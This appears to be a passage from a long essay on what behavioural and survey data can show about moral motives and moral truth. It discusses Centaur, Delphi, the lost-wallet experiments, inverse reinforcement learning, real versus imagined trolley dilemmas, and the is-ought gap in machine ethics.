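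Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six further kinds of experiment that were absent from its training data, one of which used choices from the Moral Machine. They report that Centaur captured behaviour robustly in all six, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so less consistently. The Moral Machine result is evidence that training on mostly non-moral choices can help a model predict moral ones. However, they give that result only as a log-likelihood in a chart, not as an accuracy rate, so it can't be compared with Delphi's 92.8%.

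Accounts differ on whether those dilemmas were new to Centaur. Binz and colleagues state in their paper that the moral paradigm was not in the training data in any form, and none of the forty tasks in their full table of results is a moral dilemma. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, a press release from Helmholtz Munich, the research centre behind the project, lists moral dilemmas among the contents of Psych-101, but the paper is the better authority on its own data.

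Binz and colleagues also estimated the best score that random variation in people's answers would allow in two sets of experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later. Centaur was able to exceed this ceiling because it was given each participant's earlier choices, which reveal something about the person. Suppose that two moral cases both split 55/45 and that everybody answers the second as they answered the first. A machine given a person's first answer can then predict their second every time. The 72% limit therefore applies only to a machine that has no information about the individual. When Centaur had to predict each response independently, it did about as well as the specialised models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling.

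### Does Centaur explain choices or only predict them?

In the preprint, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how the mind works across tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The comment also notes that the claims were more modest in the later *Nature* article. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a related concern about treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms. Two systems can produce the same choices in different ways, as a person and a pocket calculator do when they answer 7 × 8.

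Binz and colleagues do have evidence beyond choices. Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity in people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. The predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press buttons. As Binz and colleagues acknowledge, Centaur may have done well there because it is good at predicting which button people press. The improvement over Llama was marginal for brain activity during reading.

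A more basic concern is that Centaur may rely on shortcuts. Because people often repeat their choices, a model could predict the next choice from the previous ones and ignore the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested smaller models of the same type by removing parts of the text in 32 experiments, such as the instructions, the feedback or the earlier choices. The models' use of this information varied with the task in a way that is hard to explain by shortcut learning alone. But the paper also concludes that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

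A model that predicts choices well does not seem to explain them on its own, but it can help people find an explanation. Binz and colleagues give an example in which participants chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. One explanation, generated with the language model DeepSeek-R1, was that participants counted the positive ratings and used the best expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that another language model, Centaur, predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but a positive rating from a more reliable expert. A simple formula that combined the number of positive ratings with the reliability of the experts fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the tie-breaking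 rule, on a measure where lower is better.

Researchers have used this method on moral choices too. Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths introduced it in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020) with Moral Machine data, using a neural network's predictions to find considerations that a simpler model had missed. In both studies, the large network shows how much is left to explain, and the explanation itself is the short formula at the end, which people can read and argue with.

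### Where accuracy falls

Averages and majority labels can hide poor predictions for whole groups. If a tenth of the population disagrees with everyone else on every case, a machine tested against majority labels can be wrong about every member of that group and still score 100%. To detect this, researchers need to know who gave which answer. Jiang and colleagues did not collect demographic information on the crowdworkers who rated Delphi's answers, so nobody can break the 92.8% down by age, sex or background.

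Delphi learned from the Norm Bank, whose labels came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. It shows some knowledge of other customs, such as that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also calls eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it unclean and offensive. These individual examples don't show how much accuracy falls from one country to another.

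The Moral Machine data suggest that a model's accuracy could fall a good deal across countries. Respondents in China had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old than the world average, while respondents in the United States had a stronger one. A model with one set of averaged weights would overstate this preference in China and understate it in the United States. Centaur has a similar weakness, since Psych-101 leans heavily towards Western, educated and fairly rich participants. Binz and colleagues would like to add details such as age and personality in future versions, so that a model can learn how individuals differ.

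Delphi's accuracy also depends on wording. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi's output disagreed. The error rate was 1.3% overall and about 6% for statements about people's social and economic status. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. They took this to mean that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. Some of the errors may also come from ambiguity, because "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be a claim about morality or about North Korean law, and denying the legal claim isn't prejudiced.

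Delphi did fairly well when researchers tested how added context changed its judgements. They wrote 259 situations of varying complexity, and adding a detail always shifted Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's. When the size of the shift also had to match, agreement was 74.5%.

Visitors to Delphi's website had submitted over four million questions by 2022, many of them unlike anything in the Norm Bank. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, one critic asked Delphi about spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated $15 as reasonable, and both $15,000 and $15 million as okay. Only $15 billion got a negative judgement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that on unusual queries, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make.

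They tried to reduce such errors with a hybrid system. It rewrites a query in several ways, splits it into parts, and collects Delphi's judgement on each version along with the output of hand-written rules such as "do not kill". Some of these judgements will contradict each other, so the system looks for the final verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid system raised accuracy by 3.7% on a set of morally charged questions from the website and lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

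## What do recorded choices leave open about a person's motives?

A shop's ledger can show that the owner charged every customer the same price for twenty years without showing why. Immanuel Kant used a similar example in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His shopkeeper never overcharges inexperienced buyers, and even a child pays the same fixed price as everyone else. Kant thought this conduct was not enough to show that the man acts from duty, meaning that he is honest because honesty is right. A sensible shopkeeper with plenty of trade would keep his prices fair out of self-interest. Kant also considers whether the man treats his customers equally because he is fond of them, but sees no reason to assume so.

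All three shopkeepers would leave the same ledger, and they would act differently only in circumstances that may never have come up. The self-interested man might overcharge a tourist who is leaving on the next boat, and the affectionate one might overcharge someone he strongly dislikes. Philosophers disagree about whether a right act needs a right motive, but anyone trying to predict what the tourist will pay has a practical reason to care about the shopkeeper's motive.

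### When almost every case had a witness

Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest finder returns 95% of the lost wallets she finds, whether or not anybody is watching. A reputation-seeker also returns 95% when somebody is watching, but only 20% when nobody is. A researcher has 200 recorded cases for each of them. Somebody was watching in 98% of the cases, but the records don't show whether anybody was watching in any given case.

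| Expected returns | Honest finder | Reputation-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 196 watched cases | 186.2 | 186.2 |
| 4 unwatched cases | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| All 200 cases | 190 | 187 |

The researcher sees only the bottom row, where the gap is three wallets. The honest finder's total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 3.1 wallets, slightly more than the gap. She would return fewer wallets than the reputation-seeker in about one in five pairs of records.

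A classifier that always predicts "returned" would be right about 95% of the time for her and 93.5% of the time for him. On unwatched wallets, it would still be right 95% of the time for her, but only 20% of the time for him. The researcher would not see this drop in a test set from the same source.

More rows of the same kind would help little. The researcher would need about 1,400 cases to distinguish a 93.5% return rate from a 95% one fairly reliably, and would still know only the rate. An honest but absent-minded finder who forgets to return 6.5% of the wallets she finds, whether or not anyone is watching, would have the same rate as the reputation-seeker.

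An extra column recording whether anyone was watching would help far more to tell the two finders apart. Both are equally likely to return a wallet when watched, so the 196 watched cases don't help distinguish them. The four unwatched cases are very good evidence, because the honest finder returns all four with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%, while the reputation-seeker does so with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.16%, about 500 times less. But four returned wallets would not prove that the finder acts from duty. She might believe that God is watching, or hate to think of herself as a thief.

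### Inferring goals from behaviour

Some computer scientists try to infer people's goals from their behaviour automatically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system learns to act in ways that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function she seems to be pursuing. The method is attractive because a goal should apply to new situations better than a list of past acts does.

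Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that observation alone cannot identify the goal. They split a person into two hidden parts. One is her reward function, R. The other is her planner, p, which turns a goal into conduct and includes all her rationality, biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

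p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. This observer is much better off than the researcher with 200 rows, because he knows what the finder does when nobody is watching and can predict everything she will ever do. He still can't tell how to divide π into p and R, as two imaginary finders show:

| | Rational finder | Anti-rational finder |
|---|---|---|
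| Reward for returning the wallet | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for keeping it | −1 | +1 |
| How she chooses | Highest reward | Lowest reward |
| What she does | Returns it | Returns it |

The trick works for any person and any goal. Let −p be the planner that does with each goal what p would do with the opposite goal, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. Someone with the opposite goal and the opposite way of pursuing it behaves the same as the original person in every situation, so no further observation could tell the two apart.

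Other odd explanations fit too. The finder may have no goals and simply do what π specifies, like a reflex. Or she may want exactly what she does at every moment, which would mean she has never made a mistake. Every possible reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from it.

Scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The program for the anti-rational finder is the program for the rational one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot settle whether she is rational or anti-rational.

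The reflex explanation may even be simpler than the sensible one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and the reflex explanation contains almost nothing else. A sensible explanation also has to specify where she falls short of her own goals, and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Working out what chocolate was really worth to these people requires separating their liking for it from the effect of an irrelevant number, which takes a lot of detail.

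Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about opposite goals, assuming that the programming language can express things like a minus sign briefly. They need this assumption because somebody could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the odd ones, and support this with qualitative arguments. The proof is worrying on its own. A machine assistant that mistook the rational finder for the anti-rational one would predict her behaviour perfectly, but would try to help her keep other people's wallets when she wants to return them.

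### Assumptions, speech and interventions

Nobody would take the anti-rational finder seriously, and the natural reply is that people are at least roughly rational. A common version of this assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. For a finder with two options, it can be written as

P(return) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

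Here d is how much more she values returning the wallet than keeping it, and β is how reliably she acts on her values. The modeller rules out the anti-rational finder in advance by requiring β to be positive. With β = 1, a return rate of 95% implies d ≈ 2.9, and a rate of 20% implies d ≈ −1.4. If the researcher had recorded who was watching, she would therefore estimate that an audience adds about 4.3 to d for the reputation-seeker and nothing for the honest finder.

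A noisily rational model works less well when people make systematic mistakes. Suppose a finder means to write to the owner but puts it off every evening and never does. Under the model, each evening counts as further evidence that she doesn't care much about the owner. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Owain Evans and colleagues handled some such cases by building specific biases into the model, such as overweighting the present, and inferring the bias and the preferences together. But the modeller has to know which bias to include, and psychologists have described hundreds.

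Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge each other's goals and irrationality, and often agree, although the proof applies to human observers too. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, not that motives are unknowable. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a machine would need some of them built in because it could not learn them from observation alone.

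A researcher could also ask the finder why she returned the wallet. If we assume that people mostly say what they think, a one-sentence answer can be better evidence of her motive than a hundred returned wallets. Her answer is still behaviour, though, and an agent who always defeats her own goals would presumably also fail to tell the truth when she tried to.

What people say about their motives can also be unreliable. The self-interested shopkeeper has a reason to claim that he acts from duty. Kant thought that even sincere people could not be sure of their own motives, because a hidden impulse of self-love might be the real cause of an act that seems dutiful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite psychological research that raises similar doubts, including a finding that the order of questions can change what people report about their values.

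Researchers can also change one circumstance and see whether the conduct changes. The proof still holds, because an observer who knows π already knows how every such experiment would turn out. But real researchers don't know π, and most are willing to assume that people are not anti-rational, so these experiments are probably their best way to distinguish between ordinary motives. For example, someone who suspects the shopkeeper of self-interest can send in a tourist, to see whether he treats a customer who is unlikely to return the same way.

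### Varying what is in the wallet

The lost-wallet experiments tested several motives in this way. Cohn and colleagues used transparent cases so that recipients could see the contents. Each case held business cards, a grocery list and a key, and some also held the local equivalent of US$13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team added a version with US$94.15. Recipients in those three countries reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

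Simple self-interest can't explain this, since the fullest wallet is the most profitable one to keep. Concern for the owner can't fully explain it either. In a simplified version of Cohn and colleagues' model, a recipient reports the wallet if

a(m + k) + t(m) > m + c

Here m is the money, k is what the key is worth to the owner, and c is the effort of writing an email. The number a is how much the recipient cares about the owner's welfare compared with her own, and t(m) is how bad she would feel about being a thief. Each extra dollar adds a to the left side through concern for the owner, and 1 to the right side. If people care less about a stranger than about themselves, a is below 1, so without t, more money would make them less likely to report the wallet. Cohn and colleagues call t theft aversion, and they need it to explain why people were more likely to report wallets with more money.

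The key appears in the formula only once because it is valuable to the owner but not to the recipient. Leaving it out reduces only the altruistic reason to report the wallet, so Cohn and colleagues handed in some wallets with US$13.45 and no key. Recipients were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with the key than one without it, which the researchers took as evidence that concern for the owner was part of the motive.

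Cohn and colleagues' evidence for theft aversion came from surveys in which people imagined receiving one of the wallets and rated how much keeping it would feel like stealing. The ratings rose with the amount of money but did not differ reliably between wallets with and without a key. The formula requires this pattern, although the people who gave the ratings weren't the ones who received the wallets.

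Cohn and colleagues also considered less flattering explanations: people might fear punishment more when more money is at stake, report the wallet but pocket the cash, or expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet. Bystanders, security cameras and differences in American states' lost-property laws did not explain the effect of money. The wallets that the team collected still contained more than 98% of the money, and a survey gave no sign that people expected a bigger reward for a fuller wallet.

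The evidence about money and the key is strong because the researchers controlled what was in each wallet. The evidence about being watched is weaker because they could not control which buildings had cameras. Scientific American also points out that the study doesn't measure what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. Every recipient was an employee at a counter who had just accepted the wallet from somebody, so at least one other person always knew who had it, which makes nearly all the rows a bit like the 196 watched cases.

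The key might also have influenced receptionists for reasons other than sympathy. A receptionist could reasonably think that a man who has lost his key is more likely to come in and ask about it, and that having done nothing would then be awkward.

Even on Cohn and colleagues' reading, the experiment reveals motives in a population, not in any particular person, because each person received only one wallet. The 9.2-point difference shows that the key affected what some recipients did. But like the shopkeeper's ledger, the data don't show whether the receptionist at one hotel wrote to the owner for his sake, to avoid feeling like a thief, or because her employer has a policy on lost property.

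Mistaken beliefs about motives can also lead to wrong predictions. Cohn and colleagues surveyed members of the public, whose answers suggested that they had misjudged the effect of money because they overestimated other people's self-interest and gave little weight to theft aversion.

### Imagined and real dilemmas

Many records used to study moral motives contain only imagined choices. The most famous example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists often read a motive into the answer. They assume that a person who would divert the trolley is a consequentialist, concerned with total harm, and that a person who would not is a deontologist, who refuses to do harm herself.

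Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what they do. Students first rated the options in ten such dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came one at a time to a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned that only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

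Only 16% of the students who faced the dilemma did not press the button, while 34% of those who imagined it said they would not. The earlier ratings predicted the imagined choice, with the odds of pressing rising by a factor of 2.14 for each unit of preference for consequentialist options. The factor for the real choice was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. But students with more consequentialist ratings pressed the real button faster and reported less doubt and discomfort. The ratings may have reflected students' feelings about the decision better than the decision itself.

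In earlier research, people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in hypothetical dilemmas, which raised the suspicion that "consequentialist" answers come from a lack of empathy. Bostyn and colleagues found the same association in their students' ratings, but psychopathic traits did not predict who pressed the real button. They inferred that the students who pressed it were genuinely concerned for the greater good. That inference seems too strong. Only about thirty students did not press the button, which makes it hard to detect what set them apart. Even if a lack of empathy were ruled out, the others could have pressed it for reasons besides the greater good.

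Students might also have guessed that the shocks were fake. On average they thought this was 55% likely, but only 12 were certain, and most felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

Evans and Brandt (2019) raised a more serious objection to the comparison between the odds ratios of 2.14 and 1.35. One result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. In a rough check using the published figures, the logarithms of the odds ratios are 0.76 and 0.30, with standard errors of about 0.35 and 0.36. The difference is 0.46, with a standard error of about 0.50, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Evans and Brandt's own test of the difference was not significant either.

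In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point and added that the study was much too small to test the difference properly. They still thought it gave good evidence against a strong link between the ratings and the real choice. Two other critics, Plunkett and Greene, combined students' ratings of both options into one score and found a marginally significant link with real behaviour. Bostyn and Roets considered that score flawed because someone who likes both options can get the same score as someone who likes neither.

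Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argued that answers to hypothetical dilemmas have value even if they fail to predict behaviour. Few people will ever face such a dilemma, but many will judge somebody who has, and the answers may help to explain those judgements. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that they had already made such a comparison. Bostyn and Roets replied that one of those earlier experiments had involved distributing extra charitable meals, so nobody came face to face with a victim.

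Later work found a clearer link. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies in which 794 participants chose between letting two people receive painful electric shocks and having a third person receive one instead. This time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, written for a general audience, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

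*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the tracks in trolley problems with one-dollar bonuses. Its 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier, and those answers still predicted some of their choices with real money. The link was clearest for people who consistently chose the least harmful option. As in the mouse study, antisocial traits did not predict worse behaviour when the stakes were real. However, one dollar is a small stake, and this was not a repeat of the mouse experiment.

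These studies suggest that imagined choices are probably of some use for predicting real ones, but the prediction is far from precise. They also show how easily researchers build a motive into a label. Dickinson classified leaving the lever alone as an "immoral omission" whenever more bonuses lay on the main track, even in the case of five bonuses against one, where he accepts that there is a moral argument for doing nothing.

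The most direct evidence that one choice can have many motives comes from the studies with human volunteers, because the participants explained their choices. Some gave textbook reasons, such as that it is better for one person to suffer than two. But one participant thought the pair should take the shock because they had each other, while the person alone was already unlucky. Another said that fate had decided who sat where, and did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. In a data set, both would appear as people who let two others get hurt, and a psychologist might well call both deontologists, although neither appealed to a rule against doing harm.

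Every participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain more fairly. According to Bostyn, people's first decision did not predict their second. This is compatible with two-thirds of them repeating their choice. If 79% of people choose a given option in each round and the two choices are independent, then 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 33% will switch. Someone who switched to be fair would look inconsistent if the data didn't record who had already received a shock.

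### Behaviour readers and mind readers

An observer who knows only what people do can predict a great deal about them, but whether such an observer could also be moral is less clear. In *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers* (2015), which is mainly about animals, the philosopher Susana Monsó argues that it could. In this debate, a mind reader attributes mental states to others, such as pain or a wish to be left alone, and a behaviour reader does not.

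Monsó argues that one form of empathy can make a behaviour reader moral even if it can't understand how its acts affect others' wellbeing. Suppose a chimpanzee sees another one screaming and cowering, and her distress at the sight moves her to comfort him. Her distress is *about* his behaviour, unlike a bad mood that she has merely caught from him. If she reliably reacts this way, her emotion responds to something that matters morally, because animals that scream and cower are usually suffering. On Monsó's account, this can be enough for her to be moral, whether or not she knows that he has feelings.

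This matters because it is hard to tell from conduct alone whether an animal reads minds or only behaviour. A mind reader also has to learn that another animal is in pain from its screaming and cowering, so a behaviour reader that responds directly to those signs would comfort the same animals at the same moments. Researchers who study whether chimpanzees read minds have argued about this problem for decades. If Monsó is right, people can make a case for animal morality without solving it first.

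Motives still matter in her argument. The chimpanzee counts as moral because of its motives, so one that comforted others only to get food afterwards would not count as moral, even if it behaved in exactly the same way. Howard and Muntean's artificial agent also works from behaviour, with the help of an intention column that somebody else fills in, but nothing in the model corresponds to being distressed by this information.

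One objection to Monsó's account is that behaviour doesn't always show whether someone is suffering. A behaviour reader would comfort an actor who is pretending to cry and ignore somebody who suffers quietly. Monsó could fairly answer that mind readers also make these mistakes, and that her account requires the response to be reliable, not infallible. But a mind reader can correct her mistake when she learns that the man is acting, whereas a behaviour reader can at best learn that crying on a stage differs from crying elsewhere.

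A behaviour reader would also miss much of what people care about when they judge one another. It could tell a lie from an honest mistake only by outward signs, and it could not resent an insult because of the contempt behind it. This is compatible with Monsó's argument, since a creature can be moral in a limited way, but it restricts how much of human morality her account could cover.

The key in the lost wallet is a particularly hard case for a behaviour reader, because the owner is not at the counter showing distress that it could respond to. A receptionist who writes to him because of the key has to realise what it would be like for a man she has never met to be locked out of his home. A behaviour reader might learn from past cases that people who return keys are thanked, but it would then be returning them for much the same reason as the reputation-seeker.

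## Can a record of what people do or approve show what is right?

Suppose a researcher had perfect wallet data. She knows what everybody would do with a lost wallet, why they would do it, and what they would think of somebody else who did it. She might still want to know whether keeping the wallet is wrong. A natural argument would be:

1. Nearly everyone disapproves of keeping a lost wallet.
2. Therefore, people ought not to keep lost wallets.

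Both statements may well be true, but the second doesn't follow from the first, which is only a fact about opinions. The argument becomes valid if the researcher adds that people ought not to do what nearly everyone disapproves of. But that is a moral principle, and not a very plausible one, since it would have made it wrong to be the first person to oppose a popular injustice. More data can't establish the principle. If a survey found that 95% of people accept it, she would have learned another fact about opinions, and would need the same principle to conclude that they are right.

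### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume gave the best-known statement of this problem in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He complained that writers on morality begin with claims about what is true of God or human affairs, then move without warning to claims about what people ought to do. Since "ought" expresses something new, he wanted them to explain how they could deduce it from entirely different claims.

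Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply this to machines that learn their values from people. Because philosophers disagree about how far Hume's point extends, Kim and colleagues use a modest version by Daniel Singer, on which no valid argument leads from premises without normative content to a "relevantly normative" conclusion. The word "relevantly" excludes logical tricks such as inferring "grass is green or lying is wrong" from "grass is green", which is valid but couldn't help anyone find out whether lying is wrong.

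Kim and colleagues use Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn conversation from Twitter users, as an example of what can go wrong. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Better teachers would have prevented this failure, but Kim and colleagues doubt that better teachers would solve the general problem. People have biases that they don't notice and that conflict with their own moral beliefs, and researchers have found that irrelevant factors sway professional ethicists too. A developer who wants only unbiased verdicts also needs a way to recognise bias, and can't get it from the verdicts themselves.

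Kim and colleagues accept that the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever those are, would fill the gap in the argument. But this premise is itself a claim about what ought to happen, so it also needs a justification.

In their own proposal, the principles come from ethical theory, and developers use data only to check whether a given act satisfies them. One of the principles concerns whether everybody could act on the same reasons. Suppose an ambulance driver uses her siren on every trip, emergency or not, because it gets her there sooner. Kim and colleagues write her plan as

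C(a) ⇒ A(a)

where a is the driver, C is her reason (the siren saves time) and A is the act (using it). The arrow means that she takes C to justify A. Her plan passes only if she can rationally believe that everyone with this reason could do the same while the siren still saved her time. If all ambulances used sirens on all trips, other drivers might start to ignore them, and the plan would fail. Whether drivers would do so is a factual question, which a survey or a trained model could help to answer. But no survey of drivers could establish that this is the right test. Kim and colleagues leave that to moral philosophy, and say that they aren't trying to defend their principles in this paper.

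### Delphi and its critics

Collecting opinions is not by itself the mistake Hume described. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, one that predicts people's judgements, and its website warned users not to take its output as advice. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system that generates moral judgements can't avoid being normative. To call an act wrong is to say that people ought not to do it.

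Rewording the output as "Most American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would answer part of this objection, because that forecast can be accurate even if the crowdworkers are mistaken. But Talat and colleagues also object to the way the Delphi team described its work. They quote an early claim that Delphi can "reason about equity and inclusion", which goes beyond reporting people's opinions. They add that diversity in the data, which the team presented as a strength, is useful only for description. A description of people's morality should include conflicting verdicts because people do disagree, but giving a single verdict on each act requires deciding whose verdict prevails.

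Some of the verdicts aren't moral ones. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" is "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice but hardly a moral criticism. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, found the same confusion when they gave Delphi 16 descriptions of people breaking social conventions. People had rated such behaviour at 0.2 on average, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong, including one in which a man puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad.

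Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to know which general principles Delphi had learned from its examples. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use on people, and phrased many of the questions in several ways because Delphi's answers depend on wording.

| Questionnaire | Delphi's answers |
|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Ranked personal rights and freedoms first, then religion and purity, then community |
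| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty, with loyalty last |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Agreed that everyone's welfare counts equally, but rejected harming someone for the greater good |

Delphi's verdicts on longer stories did not always fit this pattern. It answered "it's ok" to diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers to one, which harms someone for the greater good. It rejected pushing a man off a bridge for the same purpose, as well as the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas. It also rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the statement that such an action may be wrong, although one of them must be true.

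The overall pattern resembles the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably also supplied most of the labels. The evidence for this link is indirect, because Fraser and colleagues inferred the labellers' politics from general studies of crowdworkers. But whoever supplied the labels, a single verdict would misdescribe a divided population. According to press reports, an early version of Delphi answered "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", while the version that Fraser and colleagues tested answered "it's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most.

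Delphi would describe people's moral views better if it reported percentages, but Fraser and colleagues doubt that this would help anyone build an ethical machine. If 70% of people think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong, a machine that has to choose still needs a rule for what to do with those numbers.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step, a model that learns from people's judgements and still needs principles of justice to correct it. That is a reasonable defence of Delphi as research, but less so of some of its uses. They mention later projects that used Delphi to help steer artificial agents in interactive stories towards social norms, and to detect unsafe dialogue. When an agent avoids an act because Delphi classified it as wrong, somebody has decided that the agent ought to do what Delphi's labellers approve of.

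### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Researchers face the same problem when they test a machine's ethics. A benchmark combines a data set with a measure of how well a system does on it. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that moral dilemmas can't serve as benchmarks. LaCroix explains that ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images, works as a benchmark because there is a fact about what each picture shows. If a car's choices match the Moral Machine responses, this shows only that the car does what respondents preferred on average. Anyone who then calls the car ethical is using survey data as a proxy for moral facts. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) makes the same criticism and adds that companies have a commercial reason to advertise their products as ethical, because doing so makes customers more likely to trust them.

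LaCroix also thinks that such benchmarks misuse the dilemmas. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a paper about abortion, partly because people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys. Philosophers compare it with similar cases, such as killing a man by pushing him onto the track to stop the trolley. Many people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man, although either action kills one person and saves five. Foot explained such contrasts by proposing that duties not to harm usually outweigh duties to help. LaCroix thinks the comparison shows only that if people have these intuitions, this principle explains them. Because the dilemma is designed to have no right answer, LaCroix considers it a category mistake to treat people's responses as correct answers.

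That claim is stronger than LaCroix's argument requires. A hard question can have a right answer, and many philosophers believe that pushing the man really is wrong. His objection to benchmarks holds as long as nobody has an independent way to check the answers. He accepts that dilemmas could serve as tests if we had already established the correct moral theory.

An anti-realist, who thinks there are no objective moral facts, might say that agreement with public opinion is the closest anyone can get to measuring ethics. LaCroix grants this but considers it irrelevant, because researchers often present social acceptability as something more. He arguably concedes too much. Someone who thinks moral judgements express attitudes can still oppose a practice that everyone around her supports, and anti-realism gives her no reason to replace her attitude with the average one.

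### A faithful record of a mistaken verdict

Talat and colleagues mention slavery as a practice that many Americans once thought justified. Suppose a researcher in South Carolina in 1860 had asked free white residents what people should do when they find something that belongs to somebody else. This survey is invented, but federal law at the time did require the return of people who had escaped from slavery.

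| Found | Legal owner | Act | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purse | Merchant | Returned it | Right |
| A stray horse | Farmer | Returned it | Right |
| A stray horse | Farmer | Kept it | Wrong |
| A man who escaped from a plantation | Planter | Returned him | Right |
| A man who escaped from a plantation | Planter | Hid him | Wrong |

A classifier trained on several thousand such rows would learn that it is right to return what you find to its legal owner. If the next case were a farmer hiding a woman and her child who have escaped slavery, the classifier would label his act "wrong". Most of the people who supplied the labels would have agreed, so it would do very well on a test set. That label is still mistaken, because nobody can rightfully own the woman or her child.

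Little, if anything, in the data would have revealed the error. The test labels would contain the same error, since they come from the same people as the training labels. Changing labels to match the best networks, as in the lifeboat example, would make things worse, because if a single labeller had written "right" for hiding the man, the networks would have treated that row as the outlier.

Contrast cases would help more. The data might also label it "wrong" to kidnap a free man and sell him. This differs from returning the escaped man mainly in the men's legal status, so the researcher could ask whether a law can matter that much. But the labellers thought it could. They could make their verdicts consistent either by giving up their support for slavery or by adopting a principle that slaves have no right to freedom, and consistency alone doesn't favour either option.

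If the researcher had asked more people, their disagreement would also have been a warning. According to the 1860 census, about 57% of South Carolina's population was enslaved, so a survey of everyone in the state might well have found that most people disapproved. Her finding of majority approval was true only of the people she chose to count. Nationally, enslaved people were about 13% of the population. If they were the only dissenters and three random labellers decided each case by majority vote, the dissenting verdict would win less than 5% of the time. A data set that kept every individual answer would preserve the dissent, but it wouldn't show who was right.

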